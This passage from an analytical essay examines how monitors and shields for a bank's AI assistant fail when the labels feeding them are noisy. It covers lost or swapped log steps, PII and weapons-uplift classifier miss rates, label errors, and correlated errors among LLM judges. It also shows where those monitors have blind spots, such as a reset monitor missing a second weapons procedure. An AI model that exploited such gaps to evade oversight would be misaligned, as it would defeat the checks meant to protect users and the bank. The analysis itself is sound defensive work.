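Engineers had to monitor systems through unreliable records long before language models. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) mention the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data reach the ground out of order, with some low-priority messages arriving days late. They ask which temporal formulas still get correct verdicts under such conditions. The small literature on this question includes a survey by Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (2023). Most recently, in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) extended temporal logic with operators for the faults, so that one can prove claims about the faults in the same language as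 the rules.

Both papers cover four faults in a trace. A step can go missing, two neighbouring steps can change places, a step can appear twice, or a different set of propositions can replace the right one. A wrong label causes the last fault, which both papers call corruption. A formula is immune to a fault if the fault never changes the monitor's verdict. Kauffman and colleagues also define a weaker property, under which a particular verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reports it on the faulty trace, it is also the correct verdict on the original.

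Applied to the bank's rules, the definitions give these answers.

| Fault | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | "Violated" is trustworthy | "Violated" is trustworthy | No verdict is trustworthy |
| Neighbouring steps swapped | Immune | Verdict can change | Verdict can change |
| Step recorded twice | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Wrong labels at a step | Verdict can change | Verdict can change | Verdict can change |

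A missing step can hide a violation of Rule 1 or Rule 2, but it can't create one. If the record contains a leak, restoring a lost step doesn't undo it. Ferguson and colleagues prove the general result that a "violated" verdict can be trusted despite lost steps if adding steps to a violating trace never repairs it. Rule 3 doesn't meet this condition, because the lost step may have been the customer's consent. A "satisfied" verdict on Rule 3 is also unreliable, because the lost step may have been a leak that came before the consent.

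Swapping two steps doesn't affect the verdict on rule 1, because that rule checks each step on its own. Rules 2 and 3 depend on the order of steps, so a swap can turn a violation into permitted behaviour or the reverse. Repeating a step doesn't affect the verdict on any of the three rules, because none of them uses X ("next"). It would matter for `G(fraud_report implies X freeze_card)`, which requires a card freeze immediately after every fraud report. If the log recorded the fraud report twice, the step after the first copy would be the second copy instead of the card freeze, and the monitor would report a violation.

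Kauffman and colleagues conclude that many of the most common properties can survive unreliable channels. This is less encouraging for the bank than it sounds, because the bank's main fault is corruption, and Ferguson and colleagues prove that a formula is immune to corruption only if its verdict is the same on every trace. Changing one step at a time can turn any trace into any other trace of the same length. If no single change affects the verdict, then no series of changes does either, so all traces of that length must get the same verdict. `G F login`, which means that customers will keep logging in forever, is immune. No finite record can confirm or refute it, so its monitor always reports "undecided" and is useless in practice.

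A verdict can also be trustworthy only because the monitor never reports it. Ferguson and colleagues found that two of Kauffman and colleagues' results about lost steps, stated as equivalences, hold in only one direction. The counterexample for one of them is a plain "always" formula, for which the monitor never reports "satisfied".

The polarity result is consistent with these papers but makes a narrower assumption about errors. The papers define corruption so that any proposition at a step may change in either direction, while the polarity result allows each proposition to change in only one. I think the narrower assumption is more useful for classifiers, because a classifier's owner can usually choose a threshold that makes one kind of error rarer than the other.

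Another way to limit corruption is to assume that at most l steps in a session carry wrong labels. Ferguson and colleagues prove that k + l labelled occurrences of an event then guarantee at least k real ones, and that no smaller number is enough. The guarantee holds because each faulty step can add at most one false occurrence. If the bank were sure that a session had at most two faulty steps, three labelled uplift requests would prove that at least one was real. However, a session with no labelled requests could still contain two real ones.

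The bank could turn this into a rule that restricts the assistant only after three labelled requests. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, the share of harmless 100-message sessions that end up restricted would fall from 63% to about 8%. But a user who makes three real requests, each with a 20% chance of being missed, would trigger the restriction only if the labeller caught all three, so the share of such users who avoid it would rise from 0.8% to 49%. That would be a terrible trade-off for weapons uplift, although it might be sensible for a rule about rude language.

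A second record can also help if its faults are of a different kind. Another theorem by Ferguson and colleagues considers two logs of the same events. In one log, two neighbouring entries may have been swapped, and in the other, one entry may be wrong. If both logs show the same three different events in the same order, the first two entries are certainly right, which neither log alone could establish. The third might still be wrong, because the first log may have swapped it with a fourth event while the second log recorded it incorrectly. For the bank, however, a second classifier run on the same messages makes the same kind of errors as the first.

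### Resetting the monitor

Because a violation is final, one false alarm can end useful monitoring. With the rates from the Rule 1 example, a monitor that only reports would raise its first alarm at about the 34th outgoing email on average. That alarm would have a two-in-three chance of being false, and the monitor's verdict could not change during the remaining 966 emails.

The resetting variant of Alamdari and colleagues' monitor is a response to this problem. They say it is meant to monitor for "reasonable compliance", so that a company can see how often an assistant breaks a rule, not just whether it ever did. The idea comes from work by Maggi and colleagues on monitoring business processes. Alamdari and colleagues used the resetting variant in their auditing experiments, and also ran it with perfect labels to work out the correct answers.

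For Rule 1, the reset works as intended, because whether an email breaks the rule doesn't depend on anything that happened before it. Over the 1,000 emails, the monitor would report about 29 violations, and staff could check each one.

For Rule 3, as the bank's five-step session showed, the reset discards a real permission as soon as the customer gives it. It also discards a false one immediately, so a false report of consent no longer allows the email in later steps. Rule 3 would in effect work like Rule 1, except when consent and the email fall in the same step.

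Rule 2 shows the limits of resetting most clearly. A false alarm about an uplift request rewrites the formula to `G not procedure` but leaves the verdict at "undecided", and the monitor resets only on a definite verdict. If the monitor only reports violations, it resets when the assistant gives its first procedure, after one false report. If a shield replaces each procedure before it enters the trace, no violation occurs, so the monitor never resets and the restriction lasts until the session ends. Resetting therefore doesn't help in the 63% of harmless sessions in which a shield wrongly withholds procedures.

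Restarting the monitor after an alarm can also discard a restriction that the bank wants to keep. Suppose a user asks for help with a weapon, the labeller correctly detects the request, and the assistant gives a procedure anyway. A monitor that only reports violations raises the alarm and then restarts with the original Rule 2. If the assistant then gives a second procedure before the labeller detects another such request, the monitor reports nothing.

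## How often are the labels wrong, and is there always a right answer?

The error rates given so far for the bank, such as a 5% miss rate for personal data or a 1% false-alarm rate for uplift requests, are hypothetical. In tests from 2025 and 2026, detectors missed anywhere from almost none to more than 90% of the personal data in a text, depending on the kind of data, the language, and whose labels counted as correct. For weapons uplift, the evidence comes from the laboratories that run the classifiers, and they don't report both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate on the same traffic for either of the two systems described below.

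Most researchers report recall, precision or F1. Recall is the share of true cases that the labeller finds, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it doesn't show which of them is low. An F1 of 0.73 can mean that the labeller finds 73% of cases and 73% of its alarms are correct, or that it finds every case but more than 40% of its alarms are wrong.

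### Identifiers with a fixed format

Detectors do best on account numbers, email addresses and the like. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small classifier at Cisco to find twelve such categories of personally identifiable information (PII). They compared it with larger detectors from NVIDIA, Fastino and OpenAI. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold that kept false alarms to at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then counted misses on two sets of synthetic texts. These are some of the miss rates on one of them, AI4Privacy, which covers eight languages:

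| Category | Cisco | NVIDIA | Fastino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Phone number | 9.6% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Credit card number | 2.4% | 31.5% | 43.2% |
| Tax number | 14.6% | 36.3% | 60.5% |

Miss rates depend heavily on the test set. On the other set, Nemotron-PII, the same detectors at the same thresholds missed only 3.1%, 7.1% and 15.3% of tax numbers. NVIDIA had trained its detector on texts from that collection, which probably helped it.

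The table somewhat overstates the risk under Rule 1, which forbids any personal data in external email. Hsu and Berlin found that when the larger detectors missed a number, they had usually put it in the wrong category. NVIDIA's detector, for example, labeled a German speaker's card number as a tax number. That counts as a miss in the table, but the tax-number label would still make `personal_data` true, so the shield would block the email.

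The false-alarm limit needs adjusting in the other direction. It applies to each category separately, so a bank that counted all twelve as personal data could see false alarms in up to 1.2% of conversations, by the union bound. That is still below the 2% in the bank's example, but the bank would have to check the figure on its own email because Hsu and Berlin warn that other traffic may need new thresholds.

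The language of a text makes a large difference to how often detectors miss personal data, even when the data are numbers. Cisco's detector missed at most about 3% of card, social security and tax numbers in each of six European languages, but about 35% in Hindi and Telugu. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) tested detectors on texts that experts wrote for six fields, including finance. A hybrid system missed about 40% of the personal data, GPT-4o with a plain-language prompt missed 56%, and conventional entity recognisers, which are trained to find names of people and places, missed 64%.

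Detectors also do worse on documents than on short messages with a number in them. On legal and medical text, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports miss rates of 28% and 32% for the detector it introduces. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed only slightly more, but about three quarters of its alarms were wrong. Entity recognisers with no training on personal data are close to useless for the bank. In *PIIBench* (2026), they scored an F1 below 0.1 and found no passwords, card numbers or account numbers. The scoring is stricter than the bank needs, because a detector gets no credit if it marks one word too many, but an email with a badly marked name would still be blocked.

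### Details that identify a person only in combination

The phrase "the teacher on Mill Lane who missed two mortgage payments" contains nothing from Cisco's twelve categories, so a detector could score perfectly on Cisco's test and still let through an email containing that phrase. Privacy researchers call details such as a job or a street quasi-identifiers because they identify someone only in combination.

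*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes them, with 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages. The labels cover 51 types of detail in three tiers. The high tier holds dates of birth and sensitive facts such as religion, health and criminal offences. The middle tier holds most direct identifiers, such as names and account numbers, and the low tier holds quasi-identifiers such as city and job title. Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records.

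| Detector | F1, all details | Miss rate, high tier |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (patterns and an entity recogniser) | 0.195 | 93% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 58% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 23% |

All the detectors except Presidio did better on the high tier than on the other two, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more than 23% of the quasi-identifiers. Presidio missed 77% of them. Presidio missed 98% of details in shortened form, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 16%. Laboratories have since released stronger language models, which may do better.

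These rates are per detail, not per email. A record in *REDACT* contains 24 details on average, and a shield for Rule 1 needs to find only one. If a labeller had an independent 23% chance of missing each detail, it would miss every detail in an email containing three of them about 1% of the time. The bank's miss rate per email could therefore be much lower than the table suggests, at least for emails with many names and numbers.

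The email about the teacher is different, because finding its details isn't enough to label it correctly. Many harmless business emails mention a city or a job title, so a labeller that treated each one as personal data would block them all. Ignoring those details would let the teacher's email through. The bank needs to know whether "teacher" and "Mill Lane" together identify one person, which depends on how many teachers live there. A score for finding the two details separately doesn't measure that.

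The combination can also build up over several messages. One email might mention a teacher, the next a street, and the third some missed payments. To label the third email correctly, the bank's labeller would have to read everything the same recipient had already received. *CAMP* (2026) compares existing tools for masking personal data and lists all four as working one turn at a time.

### Weapons uplift

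Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for classifiers that watch for help with weapons, but the figures measure different things.

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system refused 0.38% of production traffic. The successor system judges each reply together with the question that prompted it. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic using the guarded model's internal activations, and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

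A refusal rate mixes correct refusals with false alarms:

`refusal rate = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a`

Both terms are at least zero, so false alarms affect at most 0.05% of queries. If real uplift requests are rare, the false-alarm rate a is therefore at most about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The bank needed the same rate under Rule 2 to keep wrongful restrictions to 5% of harmless 100-message sessions. If all the first system's refusals had been false alarms, about 32% of those sessions would have been wrongly restricted. Both session percentages assume independent errors.

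The false-alarm rate for this proposition may already be low enough, even for a rule under which each false alarm stays in effect until the session ends. But that rate is an average over everyone who uses Claude, most of whom presumably never ask about pathogens or nerve agents. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, so a chemical supplier could expect more false alarms than a bank.

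The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also exaggerates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. A refusal rate depends partly on the chosen threshold, which in their experiments they often set to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of conversations.

The refusal rate is no evidence about misses, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues studied misses by paying people to break through the system. That tests how well it resists determined attackers, but doesn't measure the share of ordinary uplift requests it misses.

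OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports misses for a monitor that covers only biology. A fast classifier decides whether a text concerns biology. If so, a reasoning model decides whether it contains dangerous help.

| Stage | Test material | Miss rate | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | Sample resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels | 4.0% | 26.3% |
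| Is it dangerous? | Hard cases labelled by biology experts | 16.2% | 35.3% |

OpenAI chose the first threshold so that the classifier would find at least 95% of biology-related content, and accepted many false alarms in exchange. A false alarm at that stage does little harm because it only sends the text on to the reasoning model.

The last column isn't the false-alarm rate. Working that out requires the prevalence, which OpenAI doesn't give alongside these scores:

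`a = (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)`

The first stage had a false-alarm rate of about 0.35% if 1% of the sample concerned biology, or 3.8% if 10% did, and the published scores fit both cases equally well.

The two recall figures shouldn't be multiplied to estimate how much dangerous content the whole monitor misses (the result would be about 20%), because the tests are too different. The first covers all of biology, including homework, while the second uses cases OpenAI picked because they were hard, such as borderline questions and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor probably misses less than 16.2% of plainly worded requests. A LessWrong commentary, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, points out that sophisticated users may get past the monitor more often than its test score suggests. The 20% miss rate assumed earlier for the bank's Rule 2 looks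 reasonable for difficult requests and pessimistic for easy ones.

### Propositions defined in a prompt

Neither Cisco nor Anthropic sells a classifier for what the bank means by `consent`, but the bank could write a definition and give it to a language model along with the conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained to read a policy and label content according to it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts them with models such as LlamaGuard, which have built-in definitions of "unsafe".

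OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends such models when the subject is nuanced, when developers have few labelled examples, and when good labels matter more than speed. The first two conditions fit `consent` well. According to TechInformed, the models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies at once, but classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

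A public test in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the error rates. It uses 543 conversations written for the test, each with a company policy that the assistant either follows or breaks. The paper's own model reached an F1 of 73.1 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini reached 70.1. Models built for fixed safety categories scored between 13.1 and 51.1. LlamaGuard 3 scored lowest, at 13.1, although it averaged 72.1 on six ordinary safety benchmarks. A good record on a vendor's own categories is therefore poor evidence that a model can apply the bank's definition of consent.

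The bank's task should be easier than this test, because the test policies have a median of ten rules and a maximum of 91. Hoover and colleagues built their model on Qwen3, a general model, and found that Qwen3's accuracy fell as the number of rules rose from one to more than 40. They labelled their training data by asking GPT-4o about one rule at a time, because general language models judge single rules best. In a monitor with atomic propositions, the labeller likewise answers one narrow question at a time, and the formula combines the answers.

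There is less evidence about other changes in the task. Hoover and colleagues attribute LlamaGuard's low score partly to violations that unfold over several turns, so conversation length probably matters for `consent`, where the answer often depends on an earlier question. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in other languages in a chat setting, but *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says the models aren't intended for chat, so the test doesn't show how well they label text in those languages.

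None of these scores shows how much the labels change when an engineer rewords the definition. Wording clearly has some effect. Before generating their full dataset, Hoover and colleagues spent four rounds adjusting the labelling prompt and discarding ambiguous policies, until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels. The bank could measure the effect directly by running two versions of its definition on the same conversations and counting the labels that differ.

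### Mistakes in the answer key

Every miss rate is measured against a set of labels, and those labels contain mistakes too. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) reports that a simple pattern search through a dataset of supposedly masked text found 1,150 pieces of personal data still visible, including 558 email addresses and 198 phone numbers. Hsu and Berlin mention a similar finding by OpenAI, whose language-model reviewer confirmed about 10,000 items that the Privacy Filter had found and AI4Privacy's labels had left out.

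Hsu and Berlin also measured how much the answer key matters. They had GPT-5 Mini relabel AI4Privacy according to detailed written definitions, then scored the same predictions against both sets of labels. These are the results for their own detector:

| Category | Miss rate, new labels | Miss rate, original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Passport number | 3.3% | 26.0% |
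| Tax number | 14.6% | 60.6% |
| Driving licence number | 9.1% | 69.4% |
| Social security number | 7.7% | 76.3% |

The detector's output is the same in both columns. In these five categories, between 59% and 86% of the positive labels appear only in the original key. For example, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" is labeled as containing a passport number in the original key but not in the new one, because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appear in 54% of the texts that are positive in both keys but in 0.24% of those that are positive only in the original.

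The new labels are not necessarily right where they differ from the original ones. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, judged a sample of these disputes and agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of them, respectively. In some of the other cases, the number's format showed what it was. One text includes a request for "your 756.0754.6599.08", which has the format of a Swiss social security number.

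For the bank, the original labels may be closer to the truth. Vats and colleagues note that AI4Privacy generates its texts from templates, so the label probably records what kind of number the template called for. If YV9022888 were a customer's passport number, emailing it to a stranger would break Rule 1 even if no reader could tell from the sentence. The new labels measure whether a detector finds what the text reveals, but the bank's true trace consists of the facts, whether or not the text reveals them.

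The field has no common standard, which is part of the problem. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) lists three large collections of synthetic personal data, each with its own set of categories. Hsu and Berlin point out that even where the categories match, labels can differ on whether the last four digits of a card number or a business phone number count.

Errors in the answer key limit how precisely anyone can measure a classifier. A classifier's answer can be right by the key and wrong in fact, or the reverse, only where the key itself is wrong. Therefore:

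`|measured error rate − true error rate| ≤ share of wrong labels in the key`

When Hoover and colleagues had people check the labels on 25 of their test conversations, the people agreed with 24. If 4% of all the test labels were wrong, a classifier with a measured error rate of 4% could have a true error rate anywhere from 0% to 8%. The bank needed an error rate of 1 in 100,000 for a session with 1,000 labels, and it could never confirm a rate that low using test labels with so many errors.

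Labelling errors distort measured miss rates more when a proposition is rarely true. Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 emails contain personal data, and careful readers wrongly mark 10 of the other 950 as containing it. Their answer key is 99% accurate, but a perfect labeller scored against it would appear to miss 10 of the 60 emails marked positive, or about 17%.

### Terms with unsettled edges

Some disagreements remain even when nobody has made a mistake. Vats and colleagues asked two people to check the labels of 510 details, and the two agreed on the sensitivity tier 90.5% of the time. Chance alone would have produced agreement about 87% of the time, presumably because one tier was so common. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was therefore just 0.25. On the rarer and harder cases, the two people didn't reach the same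 answer very reliably using the written rules for assigning tiers.

One source of such disagreement is what Friedrich Waismann called open texture. In his 1945 essay *Verifiability*, he argued that most empirical concepts have it. New cases can always turn up that the people who fixed a word's meaning never considered. For example, we know how to use the word "cat", but no definition settles in advance whether to call something a cat if it looks like one and then grows to a gigantic size.

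The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but less clearly covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general term has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area where the rule doesn't determine the answer, so a judge has to choose. Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing that even hard cases have a right answer, which a judge can find in the principles behind the law. Even if Dworkin is right, that doesn't help the bank much, because it can't check a label against an answer that careful, well-informed readers still disagree about.

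Some text clearly counts as a `procedure`, but the boundary is unclear because explanations shade into instructions. A full recipe for a nerve agent is a procedure, while the statement that nerve agents affect the nervous system isn't. OpenAI's categories for biology separate "general scientific explanations" from help that would be meaningfully useful in making or spreading an agent. For their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least half as high on a list of criteria as a reply from an unguarded model. This cutoff makes grading consistent, but it doesn't mean that replies change from safe to dangerous between 49% and 51%.

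Benchmarks tend to leave out unclear cases. Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from their collection by hand, and when several people checked 25 of the test conversations, they always agreed with one another. Removing ambiguous rules is sensible for comparing models fairly, but the resulting scores measure performance on clear cases, and real customers will also send the bank unclear ones.

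An unsettled case leaves at least two acceptable true traces, one where the proposition holds and one where it doesn't, and the verdict may differ between them. The polarity result gives a cautious default, which for Rule 3 is to label every unclear email as personal data and every unclear reply as not consent. A "no violation" verdict is then correct however the unclear cases are resolved, as long as the clear ones are labelled correctly.

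### When the answer isn't in the text

Even when a term has a precise legal definition, the right label can remain open if the facts that decide it are not in the message. One example is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, placed Banco Popular Español under resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so linking a comment to its author required extra information that the SRB kept.

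Some of the people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive data about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice. The Court decided three points:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. The supervisor didn't have to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish that.
- Pseudonymised data aren't personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the recipient can't identify the people behind the comments, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
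- The right perspective depends on the circumstances. The duty to tell people who will receive their data belongs to the relationship between them and the SRB, so what counts is whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments.

The same comments could therefore be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Pseudonymised data in clinical trials*, notes that earlier judgments had reasoned the same way. A vehicle identification number wasn't personal data for the manufacturer but was for an operator who could link it to an owner. A changing IP address was personal data for a website operator that had the means to identify the visitor.

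These cases make some benchmark labels look arbitrary. Hsu and Berlin's new key marks the IP address in a web link to 192.168.1.100 as an identifier that the original key missed. Addresses in that range are reserved for private networks, and many homes and offices use the same ones, so this address alone identifies nobody to an outsider. Hsu and Berlin designed their detector to find every identifier and leave each application to decide which ones matter, which is the decision the bank has to make.

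Suppose the bank's assistant sends an email that says, "Customer 48213 finds the new app confusing." The text may not be personal data for a market research firm that can't match the number to a name, but it is for a debt collector with a copy of the customer list. Both would receive the same words, so no classifier that reads only the text can label both emails correctly. For the bank itself, the text is personal data in either case. The lawyers have to decide whose perspective applies under Rule 1, because under the judgment the answer depends on the purpose of the particular duty.

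Uplift is similar, because the acceptable answer can depend on who is asking. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent describes plans to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers that could also help a weapons programme. Other users don't get those answers, and requests for help with weapons stay blocked for everyone. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that OpenAI offers only to trusted organisations, including research institutes and government partners. An assistant that can't tell whether a user is a vaccine researcher has to give the request the same label in either case.

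### Sorting the bank's errors by cause

A wrong or disputed label can have three different causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier mistake | A detector misses a tax number in a Hindi message that calls it a tax number | A better model |
| Missing context | The labeller doesn't know whether the recipient of "Customer 48213" has the customer list | Information from outside the message |
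| Unsettled meaning | An account of how a poison works is detailed enough to help slightly | A decision by the people who own the policy |

Staff can usually distinguish classifier mistakes, missing context and unsettled meaning with two checks. They first give a careful reader the same text the classifier saw. If the reader confidently gets the label right, the classifier made a mistake. If the reader can't tell, staff add the missing facts, such as who the recipient is and what records it holds, and ask several readers. If the readers agree, the problem was missing context. If they still disagree, the label's meaning is unsettled.

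A better model alone reduces only the first kind of error. It might detect that information is missing and request it, but someone still has to give it access. For instance, the bank could settle the label of "YV9022888" by checking it against the customers' passport numbers it already holds, but training a model on more of other people's emails would not settle it. Where the meaning of a label is unsettled, a more capable model may label more consistently, but its labels will follow a definition that the bank never chose.

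The bank's example labeller was wrong on 24 of 1,000 emails. Suppose, for illustration, that staff trace 15 of these to classifier mistakes and 6 to missing context, and still disagree about the other 3. A model that read every text perfectly could still leave 9 wrong or disputed labels per 1,000, which is 900 times the bank's target of 1 in 100,000.

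## What happens when label errors are correlated or selected for?

Errors within a session are rarely independent, because some causes of error last longer than one message. If the bank's labeller lacks the information to determine whether a recipient holds the customer list, it will probably still lack it when the assistant sends that recipient a second email. Customers also tend to keep to one topic and similar wording, and the same classifier reads every message. Cisco's detector missed far more numbers in Hindi than in European languages, and a customer who writes her first message in Hindi will probably write the rest in Hindi.

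### One miss predicts the next

If the labeller misses 20% of uplift requests, it misses all three of a user's requests 0.8% of the time when its errors are independent and 20% of the time when they are perfectly correlated.

Most real cases lie between independent and perfectly correlated errors. Suppose the labeller misses 80% of requests from one-fifth of users, because of how they phrase them, and 5% of everyone else's. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but the chance of missing all three requests from the same user is 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³, or about 10%. After one miss, the chance of missing the same user's next request is 65%, because the first miss is evidence that this user's phrasing is hard for the labeller.

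Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, use a model that covers the whole range. Each item has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and a single number ρ gives the correlation between two readings of the same item. Applied to users instead of items, with an average miss rate b, it gives:

`P(all three missed) = b × (bs + 1)/(s + 1) × (bs + 2)/(s + 2)`, where `s = (1 − ρ)/ρ`

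| Correlation ρ | Chance of missing the second request after missing the first | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 8.8% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the risk. Zhang and Martinez measured the correlation ρ in an extreme case, where the same model reads the same text ten times. Seven open-weight models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten readings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The bank would therefore gain little by asking its labeller about the same message again. Three different requests from one user are probably less strongly correlated than ten readings of one text.

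Neighbouring messages resemble each other. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, computed 66 measures on each turn of 202 chatbot conversations and correlated each turn's value with the previous one. The average correlation was about 0.06 for the measures that depend least on earlier turns, 0.5 for measures of wording and structure, and 0.93 for running totals. The conversations came from only five German-speaking users, and the measures describe the text, not a classifier's errors. The results still suggest why errors would persist, especially for a proposition like `consent`. A labeller that rereads the whole conversation at every step gets mostly the same input each time, so it is likely to repeat a misreading.

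Correlation between false alarms can reduce the number of sessions restricted. Under Rule 2, a false-alarm rate of 1% restricted 63% of harmless 100-message sessions when errors were independent. If all those false alarms came from the one customer in twenty who keeps asking about garden chemicals, only 5% of sessions would be restricted. But those customers would be restricted in almost every session, and the bank's average would not show how badly the assistant serves them.

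### Three labellers are not three opinions

Suppose the bank asks three labellers about each email and goes with the majority, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

`3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%`

If the three labellers always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the bank gains nothing from the second and third. If instead exactly two erred whenever any did, the majority would be wrong 15% of the time, which is worse than using one labeller.

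The errors of real language models are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

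That measure doesn't apply directly to `personal_data`. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two labellers that are both wrong always agree. The bank needs to know how often they are wrong about the same email.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to this. They compare how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

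`similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)`

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models.

They also found that models used as judges give higher marks to models that make errors similar to their own. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The test covered factual and technical answers, not policy labels, but it is a reason for the bank not to build its `procedure` labeller on the same model as its assistant.

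Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models which of two answers was better and checked the choices against trusted labels. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.56 on general questions and 0.60 on safety questions. Zhang and Martinez's model describes one labeller reading three requests, but it can also be applied to three labellers reading one email. With a correlation of 0.56 and labellers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 9.1% of the time. Voting had a similarly small effect in the experiment. On general questions, the three models were right 92% of the time on average and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. On safety questions, the models averaged 71% and their majority 68%, although Hossain and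 colleagues counted ties as errors.

Adding more judges runs into a limit. If k judges have an average error correlation ρ, their average error varies as much as that of this many independent judges:

`effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)`

As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 for a correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and found that they provided 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be cases of unsettled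 meaning. But shared difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only a small part of the loss.

A lower average correlation also doesn't always mean a more reliable majority. When Hossain and colleagues reversed the trusted labels on cases that a susceptible group of judges was already getting wrong by the new standard, the majority became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Similarly, the three labellers whose errors come in pairs have an error correlation of only 0.44, but their majority is wrong more often than that of three identical labellers.

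Instead of using a majority vote, the bank can have the shield block an email if any of the three labellers flags it, because reporting `personal_data` too often is the safe error under Rule 1. A leak then requires all three to miss, which can't be more likely than a miss by the best of them alone, however their errors are related. This causes more false alarms, up to 6% if each labeller has a false-alarm rate of 2%. For `consent`, the bank would require all three labellers to report it.

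### Drawing again until something passes

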